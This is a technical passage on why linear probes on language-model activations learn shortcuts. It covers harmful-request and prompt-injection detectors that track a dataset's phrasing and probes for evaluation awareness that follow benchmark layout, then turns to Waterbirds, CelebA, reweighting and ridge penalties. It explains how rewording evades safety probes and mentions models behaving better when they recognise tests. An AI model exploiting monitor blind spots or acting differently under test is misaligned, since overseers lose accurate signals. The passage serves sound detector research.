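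A much wider representation recorded the site less strongly. For comparison, Tao and colleagues used a traditional representation of brain activity, the correlations between every pair of 424 brain regions, which has 89,676 numbers per scan. In ADHD-200, a statistic for how strongly the site separates the scans was 30 for these correlations, 524 for BrainLM's embedding and 132 for SwiFT's.

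## Probes for harmful requests and test situations that read the wording

In the brain-scan test, every patient came from one site and every control from another. Researchers who build detectors of harmful requests to language models often create the same problem by accident, taking the harmful requests from one public collection and the harmless ones from another, so that the label coincides with the collection. Requests in the two collections typically differ in length, vocabulary and phrasing, and a probe can learn any of these differences.

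Researchers train such a probe much like the one for film reviews, on the activations at one layer, usually at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). The model computes these activations from the whole request, so they can reflect its overall meaning. The probe typically classifies more than 98 percent of requests held back from training correctly, and two-dimensional plots of the activations show two separate clouds. Several research groups concluded that the models represent harmfulness internally, and proposed probes as safety detectors. Probes also need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

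### Requests from new collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this conclusion on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They used at most 500 requests per collection and held back a fifth for testing. Accuracy on the held-back requests was 98.8 to 100 percent.

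The probes were then tested on two collections of harmful requests they had not seen, HarmBench and AdvBench. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 7.5 percent of HarmBench, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version flagged 0.5 percent. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval did better, but still flagged only 29 and 13 percent, respectively.

Within the original collections, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences was 84 to 100 percent accurate, and mostly above 95 percent. Probes on a model's first layer, where little combining of words into meanings has happened, reached 94 to 98 percent. These results don't prove that probes on later layers also rely on vocabulary, but they do mean that a high score on these collections isn't evidence that a probe detects anything more.

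To find out what the probes use, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful requests by replacing the dangerous content while keeping the sentence structure and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals classified only 8 to 37 percent of the cleaned requests as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests with different sentence patterns, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent as harmless. The probes also responded to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

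The cleaned requests are better evidence than the rephrased ones because they differ from the training examples mainly in content, yet the probes still flagged most of them. The rephrasing result is harder to interpret because these probes classify most unfamiliar text as harmless, including most of HarmBench. A rephrased request might be classified as harmless only because it no longer resembles the harmful collection. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have helped to settle this, but Wang and colleagues rephrased only the cleaned requests. Either way, the probe's output depends heavily on phrasing.

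When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models judged 96.5 to 100 percent of the requests correctly in each of four collections. So the models can recognize harm, and the probe failed because it learned something else that fitted its labels.

### Which of two agreeing features a probe follows

A simple model of the activations explains why phrasing can win. Suppose that harmful content shifts the average activations by a vector *u*, and that the harmful collection's style of phrasing shifts them by *v*. In the training data the two always occur together, so the class averages differ by *u* + *v*. A linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights points roughly along this difference. Now give it harmless requests in the harmful collection's style. Measured from the midpoint between the two classes, their average lies at (*v* − *u*)/2,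 so their average score is

(*u* + *v*) · (*v* − *u*) / 2 = (|*v*|² − |*u*|²) / 2.

If this is positive, the probe classifies them as harmful. The probe therefore classifies by whichever feature shifts the activations further. The squared length of each shift acts as that feature's strength, and any overlap between the two directions cancels out. The full stop outweighed opinion in the film reviews for the same reason, since its number was three times as large.

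Width doesn't appear in the formula. Duplicating every activation would double both squared lengths, so the longer shift would still be longer. The formula is exact for a classifier that assigns each example to the nearer class average, but only approximate for other probes, which also account for how much the activations vary in each direction.

Wang and colleagues' plots fit this account. Along the directions of greatest variance, harmful requests clustered with their cleaned versions, while requests from other collections formed their own clusters.

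### A misplaced threshold or a wrong direction

A probe has a direction, which gives each request a score, and a threshold above which it flags the request. Either can fail on new data. If HarmBench requests score higher than ordinary ones but below the learned threshold, lowering the threshold solves the problem. If they don't score higher, the direction has failed, and no threshold can separate them from ordinary requests.

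In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, for one class of these attacks, fine-tuned text classifiers could not separate attacks from harmless documents at any threshold. A language model acting as a judge did separate them, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

The 7.5 percent result for Llama-3.1-8B can't distinguish these cases, because HarmBench contains only harmful requests. The same probe flagged 5.8 percent of Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. In the best case, every HarmBench request scores higher than every Dolly request, both among the flagged requests and among the unflagged ones. The only wrongly ordered pairs then combine a flagged Dolly request with an unflagged HarmBench one. They make up 5.8 percent × 92.5 percent, or 5.4 percent, of all pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95.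 In the worst case, the only correctly ordered pairs combine a flagged HarmBench request with an unflagged Dolly one, and the AUROC is 0.07. The published accuracies are therefore compatible with a direction that orders almost all pairs correctly and with one that orders almost all of them wrongly.

Later experiments on the same model suggest that a probe's direction can still partly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in unfamiliar datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, then repeatedly trained linear probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on prompts from the omitted dataset. The probe flagged 42.8 percent of HarmBench at the default threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used a similar procedure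 and found an AUROC of 0.81 for ranking HarmBench prompts above a fixed pool of harmless ones.

A probe that misses more than half of a harmful collection may still rank four pairs in five correctly, but ranking that well doesn't make it a good detector. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, David and Fomin's probe caught only 24 percent of HarmBench. Leaving one dataset out of training can also be too easy a test if a similar one stays in. AdvBench closely resembles HarmBench, and when Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two together fell from 71 to 45 percent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related precaution at Google, where developers train probes on traffic from one product and test them on traffic from another.

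Better training data can improve a probe's direction while lowering its hit rate. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a probe trained partly on "clean twins", harmless counterparts of the attacks. In new applications, it flagged 58 percent of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, while a standard probe flagged 95 percent. But it ranked attacks above their twins more reliably (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78), and training on the twins cut false alarms on such prompts from 57 to 22 percent.

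A probe's ranking can also improve even if the representation stays the same size. David and Fomin appended an instruction to classify the prompt as malicious or benign, and took the activations from the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91, or to 0.90 with the meaningless labels A and B. An instruction to read carefully raised it to 0.88, so much of the gain did not depend on classification. But on another dataset, the instruction to read carefully lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63. Across nine datasets, asking for a classification raised the AUROC by almost 0.04 on average, while asking the model to read carefully did not raise it.

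In Gemma-4-12B, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts differed greatly between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding a classification instruction raised the average to 0.90. For a probe to work on new data, this direction must be similar across datasets.

### Base models and their successors

Developers regularly replace models, so it matters whether a probe still works on the next version. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model was made by distillation, which here means training the base model on text written by a stronger model.

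The probes were trained on the 450 prompts of XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that contain the same alarming words. Vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to the label. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes on the base models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so these probes evidently use more than the words.

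In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03. If the rotation had only turned the difference between the classes away from the probe's direction, the probe would have kept a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 82 to 86 percent for the distilled models. It kept 88 to 98 percent, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

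The results were worse on OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The AUROC of the base-model probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts, but also 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38 to 68 percent of those harmless prompts, although the AUROC differed from the base model's by at most 0.042. Some of these errors may be debatable, because the labels come from OR-Bench's moderation process.

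Probe scores depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.94. Wang and colleagues also used Alpaca for the harmless examples in their main experiment, which helps to explain why their in-distribution scores were so high.

### Small and large models

The table uses Wang and colleagues' results to compare small and large models of the same family, and shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged. All HarmBench prompts are harmful and all Dolly prompts are harmless, so a good probe would flag most HarmBench prompts and few Dolly prompts. The widths come from the developers' published configurations.

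| Model | Width | HarmBench, after training on BeaverTailsEval | Dolly, after training on BeaverTailsEval | HarmBench, after training on ForbiddenQuestions | Dolly, after training on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 29.5 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5,376 | 16.5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 29.0 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
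| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 30.5 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8,192 | 21.0 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

In the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model's probe did worse on HarmBench with both training sets. A stricter threshold can't fully explain this, because it would also have reduced the flags on Dolly. The two Llama probes flagged almost the same share of Dolly, but the 70B probe caught less than half as much of HarmBench as the smaller model's probe, so it separated harmful from harmless requests less well, at least at that false-alarm rate. In nine of the 14 cases in the table, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless collection than of the harmful one.

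The Qwen family doesn't follow this pattern. Its smallest model did worst on HarmBench with both training sets, and its largest came second with one and first with the other. Width and network size also increase together within each family, so the table can't separate their effects. All seven probes could fit arbitrary labels, since even the narrowest used 2,560 numbers per request and no more than 800 training examples, so the table can't show whether that ability matters either.

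Probes trained on broader data did no worse on the larger Llama model. Fomin found an AUROC of 0.910 for a 70B model from the closely related Llama 3.3 release, against 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B. At the default threshold, the larger model's probe flagged 45.5 or 51.7 percent of HarmBench, depending on the layer, compared with 42.8 percent for the smaller model's probe. The decline that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore depend on training with a single collection of harmful requests.

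Two of Tsatsos's models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, differ in network size but have the same width, 5,120 numbers per activation. The larger model's probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on OR-Bench, against 0.70 for the smaller one. It flagged more of the toxic prompts (81 against 70 percent) and fewer of the harmless ones that sound harmful (29 against 42 percent). This is only one pair, but it suggests that a larger network can make harmfulness easier for a probe to detect, even when the representation is no wider.

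A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89 percent accuracy, so Fomin also tried removing the 16 of 4,096 usable directions that best revealed the dataset. Accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, with effects ranging from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset overlap with those the probe uses to detect attacks, so removing them discards useful information along with the artefacts.

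### Probes for test situations

Researchers also use probes to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results are misleading. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and messages from real users. But benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by options A to D, which is rare in users' messages.

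In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and layout of prompts separately, using four groups. The first two were the usual benchmark questions and user messages, matched for length. For the third, a language model rewrote user messages as benchmark questions. The fourth contained opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, which stood in for tests without a benchmark layout. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the first two groups and a paired probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified a prompt as a test.

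| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Free | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Real use | Free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the layout almost perfectly. When user messages were rewritten in a formal, academic style, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. The result was nearly the same at every layer Devbunova reported.

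The paired probe shows that a linear classifier can ignore layout when the training data contain enough conflicting examples. Its results are much weaker evidence that it learned to recognize tests, because the prompts used to evaluate it came from the same four sources as its training data. It could have learned to recognize MuTual's dialogue lines and the rewriting model's style. The opening line of a dialogue is also a questionable example of a test, since it may contain nothing that suggests one. Devbunova also ran the paired probe on 920 prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, but it classified none of them as tests.

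Other evidence suggests that activations distinguish tests from real use even after rewording. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts themselves. The best AUROC was only 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts.

They then trained probes on a different set of questions, half resembling tests and half resembling real use, and tested them on reworded versions of held-out questions. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though the rewording reduced the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own answers from 58 to 34 percent. The probes are therefore unlikely to depend on exact wording. But rewording keeps the subject matter, so they could still be using a difference in topic between the two kinds of question. Testing them on Devbunova's four groups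 would show whether they still work when the layout suggests the wrong label.

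## Widening the representation of bird and hair-colour images

The probes on small and large language models could not separate the effect of width from that of network size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) came closer to isolating width in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In one of two experiments, they computed between 1 and 10,000 features from the output of one fixed image network. The wider versions made fewer mistakes on average, but many more in the group where the classifier did worst. This is direct evidence that width can encourage shortcuts. However, the classifiers were trained with a method that requires knowing the artefact and gives extra weight to examples that conflict with it, and the effect largely disappears without that method.

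### Birds, backgrounds and group weights

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa et al. (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95 percent of the waterbirds are on an ocean or a lake, and 95 percent of the landbirds are in a forest. Bird and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

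In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough conflicting examples to measure the error in every group. To calculate average error, the experimenters weight each group by its share of the training data.

The other dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the artefact. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 photographs, or less than 1 percent.

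Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized a *reweighted objective*,

average over the training examples of (1 / *p*) × loss,

where *p* is the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the data, so the loss on each of them counts about 86 times. All four groups then contribute equally. A classifier that reads only the background gets 5 percent of the training images wrong, but those mistakes make up half of the weighted total. The method needs to know the artefact for every training example, though not for new ones.

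### Errors at different widths

For Waterbirds, the fixed network was a ResNet-18 pretrained to recognize objects in ordinary photographs. Each new feature was a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final layer, with negative sums set to zero. A linear classifier then learned from these features with no penalty on large weights. Because every feature is computed from the same numbers, even 10,000 features contain no information beyond what those numbers hold. A very small set of features loses some of that information, so at small widths, adding features also adds information.

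For CelebA, the experimenters widened all the layers of ResNet10, a small network, from width 1 to width 96, and trained the whole network each time. This changes the size of the network as well as the width of its representation, so the Waterbirds experiment better isolates the effect of representation width.

| Dataset and training method | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
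|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, reweighted | Wide enough for zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |
| Waterbirds, unweighted | All sizes | Varies | About 44% |
| CelebA, reweighted | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, reweighted | Wide enough for zero training error | 0% | Over 60% |
| CelebA, unweighted | All sizes | Varies | Over 50% |

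With reweighting, models too small to fit all the training data had the lowest worst-group error. The wide models fitted every training example, including the conflicting ones, but did worse on new examples from the smallest groups. Average test error, however, fell as model size increased.

In the rows without group weights, worst-group error was high at every size, and the wide reweighted models did about as badly. Width therefore seems to have cancelled the benefit of reweighting, and there is little sign that it made ordinary training worse. Someone who trains an ordinary probe on the 200 film reviews without knowing about the full stops can't reweight the groups, so this experiment gives no reason to expect a narrower representation to help. Pham and colleagues, who also trained without group information, found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better.

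### Counting the exceptions

A classifier with enough features can fit all its training data by following almost any rule, because it can use the peculiarities of individual examples to correct the rule's mistakes. Sagawa and colleagues call this *memorizing* the exceptions, and suggest that training tends towards solutions that memorize few examples. If the shortcut has fewer exceptions than the intended rule, a wide model would therefore learn the shortcut.

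They tested this on artificial data. Each of 3,000 training examples had 100 core numbers and 100 shortcut numbers. The core numbers were scattered around the label (+1 or −1) with a variance of 100, and the shortcut numbers around the artefact (also +1 or −1) with a variance of 1. The artefact matched the label in 90 percent of the examples. As with Waterbirds, the classifier used random features and group weights. A model too small to fit all the data had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5 percent, while the error of the widest models levelled off at around 55 percent. When they replaced the shortcut numbers with noise centred on zero, a wide model had the lowest worst-group error.

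This illustrative count assumes that the classifier follows either a pure core rule or a pure shortcut rule and memorizes the examples that rule gets wrong. The core rule averages the 100 core numbers and checks whether the average is positive. Averaging divides the variance by 100, so the average scatters around the label with a standard deviation of 1. It has the wrong sign in about 16 percent of examples, which makes 476 exceptions out of 3,000.

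The average of the shortcut numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it almost always reveals the artefact, and the shortcut rule is then wrong only on the conflicting examples. There are 300 of these if the artefact matches the label in 90 percent of cases, and 600 if it matches in 80 percent. The shortcut rule needs less memorizing than the core rule only when the artefact matches the label in more than about 84 percent of cases.

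A noisier shortcut also has more exceptions. At a 90 percent match, the count favours the shortcut only if the variance of the core numbers is at least 2.1 times that of the shortcut numbers. In the simulations, small models beat wide ones only when this ratio was at least 1. The count therefore roughly predicts where the harm begins, although a real classifier can combine both kinds of number instead of choosing one. When the groups were perfectly balanced, wider models had lower worst-group error.

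In these data, the classifier relies on the shortcut because it is less noisy than the core feature, but this need not be true elsewhere. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut matches it only 90 percent of the time, but at five times the scale. The classifier learned the shortcut first because of its larger scale. When the examples had no individual noise, the remaining errors on examples where the shortcut didn't match the label pushed the classifier towards the core feature, and it did well on new data. When each example had its own random noise, the classifier memorized those conflicting examples instead. Its training error fell to zero, so nothing pushed it to learn the core feature. Memorization can thus preserve reliance on a shortcut that is easier to learn than the core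 feature, even when the core feature is the better predictor.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of memorization inside image networks. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without group weights was 12 to 13 percentage points more accurate in training than in testing on the two conflicting groups, but the gap for the other two groups was less than 1.5 points. Switching off up to three channels, the units that each detect one pattern across an image, changed training accuracy by up to 12 points in the conflicting groups and by about 2 points at most in the others, while test accuracy on the conflicting groups remained fairly stable. This is what one would expect if those channels stored details of particular training images. But the network correctly classified only 48 percent of its training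 landbirds on water, so it was far from memorizing all the exceptions.

### A proof for very wide linear classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simpler case to prove that memorization can favour a shortcut. Each input has one core number, one shortcut number and *N* noise numbers, and a linear classifier uses all of them. Increasing *N* widens the representation. Each noise number has variance σ²/*N*, so the squared length of an example's noise stays close to σ² as *N* grows.

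When *N* is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. If the classifier adds α times one example's noise vector to its weights, that example's score changes by ασ² and the other scores hardly change. This gives memorization a precise cost. Moving one score by an amount *c* requires α = *c*/σ², which adds

α²σ² = *c*²/σ²

to the sum of squared weights.

The cost matters because of how logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear classifier, behaves when it can fit all the data. Without a penalty on large weights, it converges to the direction of the *minimum-norm separator*. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Using the shortcut or the core feature leads to different costs:

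- **Shortcut (Proposition 1).** In the proof, every shortcut number lies within 0.2 of the artefact's value. A shortcut weight of 1.3125 therefore gives each non-conflicting example a score of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05, with no memorizing. A conflicting example can score as low as −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575, so memorization has to raise its score by about 2.6. The total cost is roughly 1.7 + 6.8 × (number of conflicting examples)/σ².
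- **Core feature (Proposition 2).** The core number has a variance of at least 1, so it has the wrong sign in at least 16 percent of examples on average. A larger core weight can't correct these, so the classifier has to memorize a fixed fraction of all the examples. The cost is at least some constant × (number of all examples)/σ².

The shortcut has the lower cost if conflicting examples are rare enough. Neither cost depends on *N*. Width must be large enough to make memorization possible, but beyond that point the comparison depends on the numbers of examples and the noise.

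Theorem 1 extends the argument to classifiers that mix the two features. For a large enough *N*, it guarantees with high probability a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing, under these conditions:

- At most 1 in 2,001 training examples is a conflicting one, and there are at least 100 of them.
- The core number has a variance of at least 1.
- The shortcut number has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100*m*)), where *m* is the number of non-conflicting examples.
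- σ² is at most *m*/600².

For comparison, a reweighted classifier with no noise numbers has a worst-group error below one quarter. This part of the theorem assumes that exactly 1 in 2,001 examples conflicts, that the core variance is 1, that the shortcut has no noise and that the amount of data grows without limit.

These extreme conditions require more than 200,000 training examples, and at that size the shortcut's variance can be at most about 0.004. In Waterbirds, 1 in 20 images conflicts, so the theorem does not cover it. The proof shows that the mechanism can make a wide classifier fail badly, but only the experiments measure how much it matters at more ordinary proportions.

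### Why group weights stop working

The proof applies equally to reweighted and unweighted training, because the two lead to the same classifier once it can separate the data. The shape of the logistic loss explains this. For an example with a score of *m* on the correct side, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), which is close to e^(−*m*) when *m* is large. Multiplying it by 86, the weight for waterbirds on land, gives

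86 × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − 4.45)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.45 from the score. This subtraction matters when the classifier can't fit all the data, because scores then stay moderate. Once the classifier can fit everything, training keeps reducing the loss by scaling up all the classifier's weights, so the scores grow without limit and a difference of 4.45 becomes negligible.

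Group weights can still affect how the network learns before it reaches that end point. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40, but began to tell the two rare ones apart only at step 183. With reweighting, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They proved, in a simplified model of this process, that weights change how fast the network learns each distinction but not the final solution. The experiment involved rare classes rather than conflicting examples, but it suggests that stopping early could preserve some of the benefit of reweighting.

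The 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues support this for *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimization), a method related to reweighting that minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. On CelebA, its worst-group error was 58.9 percent after full training, 11.7 percent after a single pass through the data, and 13.3 percent with a strong penalty on large weights. Group information was essential, since ordinary training gave a worst-group error of 75 percent after a single pass.

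A strong penalty also helped the wide reweighted models in the 2020 experiments. With it, wider models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, at least over the sizes tested, but on CelebA and the artificial data, a model too small to fit the training data still did best. Preventing a perfect fit removes much of the harm from width, but not always all of it.

Even before a classifier can fit everything, extra width weakens the effect of weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated how much weight a rare class needs for its error to equal that of the common class. Their formula assumes normally distributed features and a squared-error loss. If the rare class makes up a share π of the examples, and δ is the width divided by the number of examples, the required weight is

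*r* + (*r* − 1) × δ/(2π − δ), where *r* = (1 − π)/π.

With very many examples, δ is close to zero and the weight is *r*, the ratio of the class sizes. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the examples, this weight is 4. It rises to 7 when the width is a fifth of the number of examples. Once the width reaches 40 percent of the number of examples, no weight can equalize the errors.

A representation with hundreds of numbers can behave like a much narrower one if almost all its variance lies in a few directions. Stromberg and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 to recognize straight hair in CelebA and found that three directions captured 99 percent of the variance in its last layer. Using three as the width gave a better guide to the right weight than the usual ratio of class sizes did.

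### Discarding most of the data

If a wide model follows the shortcut because the shortcut has fewer exceptions, removing examples that fit the shortcut should make the model rely on it less. *Subsampling* does this by randomly discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total.

Subsampling reversed the effect of width in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the artificial data, wider models now had lower error both on average and in the worst group. On CelebA, a wide network trained on the 3.4 percent of the data left after subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a narrow network trained on all the data with group weights. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1 and 11.3 percent. The best unweighted network had an average error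 of 4.6 percent, so both methods are worse for people who care mainly about typical examples.

The earlier count of exceptions shows why subsampling can succeed where weighting fails. In the artificial data with a 90 percent match, each conflicting group has 150 examples, so subsampling every group to that size leaves 600 examples. The core rule then has about 95 exceptions, compared with 300 for the shortcut. Group weights do not change the original counts of 476 exceptions to the core rule and 300 to the shortcut, so a classifier that fits every example still has less to memorize if it follows the shortcut.

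*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation. A classifier that separates the data with the widest possible margin places its boundary midway between the outermost examples of the two classes, and these tend to be more extreme in a larger sample. Among 1,000 values from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but among 50 it is only about 2.2. If one class has 1,000 examples and the other 50, the boundary therefore moves about half a standard deviation towards the rare class. Unequal groups within each class can similarly tilt the boundary, and subsampling makes the extremes comparable again.

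They proved that subsampling helps when the data have tails like those of a normal distribution, and makes no difference when the values are spread evenly up to a fixed limit. The benefit therefore depends on how the data are distributed as well as on the number of exceptions.

Subsampling is a poor choice when the width is well below the number of examples. Stromberg and colleagues found that a correctly chosen weight then gives a lower worst-class error, because subsampling leaves fewer examples for the same number of features. The gap closes as the number of examples grows. Weighting and subsampling both require conflicting examples, and the original film-review data has none.

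### Penalties on large weights

People who train probes often have no group labels, but they usually penalize large weights. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed how this affects shortcuts in linear regression with a *ridge penalty*, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. In their setting, each input has a core part and a correlated shortcut part, and the label depends only on the core part and random noise.

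To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the core part of an input with the core part of an unrelated input and compute *C*, the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For example, they might put a truck in front of the blue background from a picture of a boat. If the output still tends towards "boat", the background must be responsible.

With no penalty and more examples than numbers per example, *C* is zero on average. Apart from errors due to label noise, ordinary regression then recovers the true weights, which are zero on the shortcut. A ridge penalty changes this because it favours dividing the weight between correlated features, as in the film-review probe.

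Suppose there is one core number and one shortcut number, each with variance 1, and the label equals the core number. If their correlation is *a*, Bombari and Mondelli's general formula becomes

*C* = *a*²τ / ((1 + τ)² − *a*²).

Here τ is the penalty's effective strength, which is close to λ when data are plentiful. The table shows the result for a correlation of 0.9.

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight | *C* |
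|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

As the penalty grows, *C* rises and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output towards zero. The fall would not make a classifier with its threshold at zero safer, because its decisions depend only on the relative sizes of the weights, and the shortcut's relative weight keeps rising with the penalty.

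The result also depends on how simple the shortcut is. Bombari and Mondelli link simplicity to the largest variance of the shortcut part in any direction, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. In the two-number example with τ = 0.1, tripling the scale of the shortcut raises *C* from 0.20 to 0.27. Bombari and Mondelli also tested this on pictures of boats and trucks, and found that spreading the variance of the backgrounds more evenly over different directions, without counting changes in their overall size, reduced the model's reliance on them.

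A shortcut can improve predictions on in-distribution data, so the usual way of choosing λ can favour it. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, when there are enough examples and the core numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance, the λ with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in a range where *C* is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes the penalty on held-back film reviews from the same two websites would therefore tend to choose a value that makes the probe use the full stop.

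The 2019 results for ordinary training on CelebA show the same conflict, with a strong penalty reducing average test error from 5.2 to 4.2 percent but raising worst-group error from 58.9 to 62.2 percent. On Waterbirds, worst-group error rose from 40 to 78.7 percent, and average error also rose slightly. The same penalties greatly reduced worst-group error on both datasets when training used group information through group DRO, because they prevented the perfect fit that makes this information useless.

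Width matters in this analysis because surplus width acts like a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli define τ by the equation

1 − λ/τ = (1/*n*) × sum over all directions of *s*/(*s* + τ),

where *n* is the number of examples and *s* is the variance along each principal direction. If there are more directions than examples, τ stays above zero even as λ approaches zero, since otherwise the right-hand side would exceed 1. In the simple case where all directions have variance 1, τ approaches the width divided by the number of examples, minus 1. For 4,096 numbers and 200 reviews, that is about 19.5. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and directions with little variance add little to τ. Widening a representation should therefore increase reliance on the shortcut only if the added directions carry appreciable variance.

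For random features like those in the Waterbirds experiment, further widening eventually stops having an effect. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, when random features far outnumber the examples, regression on them, even with λ = 0, gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs. The strength of this built-in penalty depends on the ratio of input width to examples and on how nonlinear the features are, but not on the number of random features. In simulations with inputs of 800 numbers and 2,000 examples, the model clearly relied on the shortcut when the features were strongly nonlinear, but hardly at all when they were almost linear.

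This fits the levelling-off that Sagawa and colleagues saw in their widest models. The theorem does not strictly cover their experiments, which used group weights and a different kind of nonlinear feature, but both analyses imply that increasing the number of random features from 10,000 to 100,000 should make little difference.

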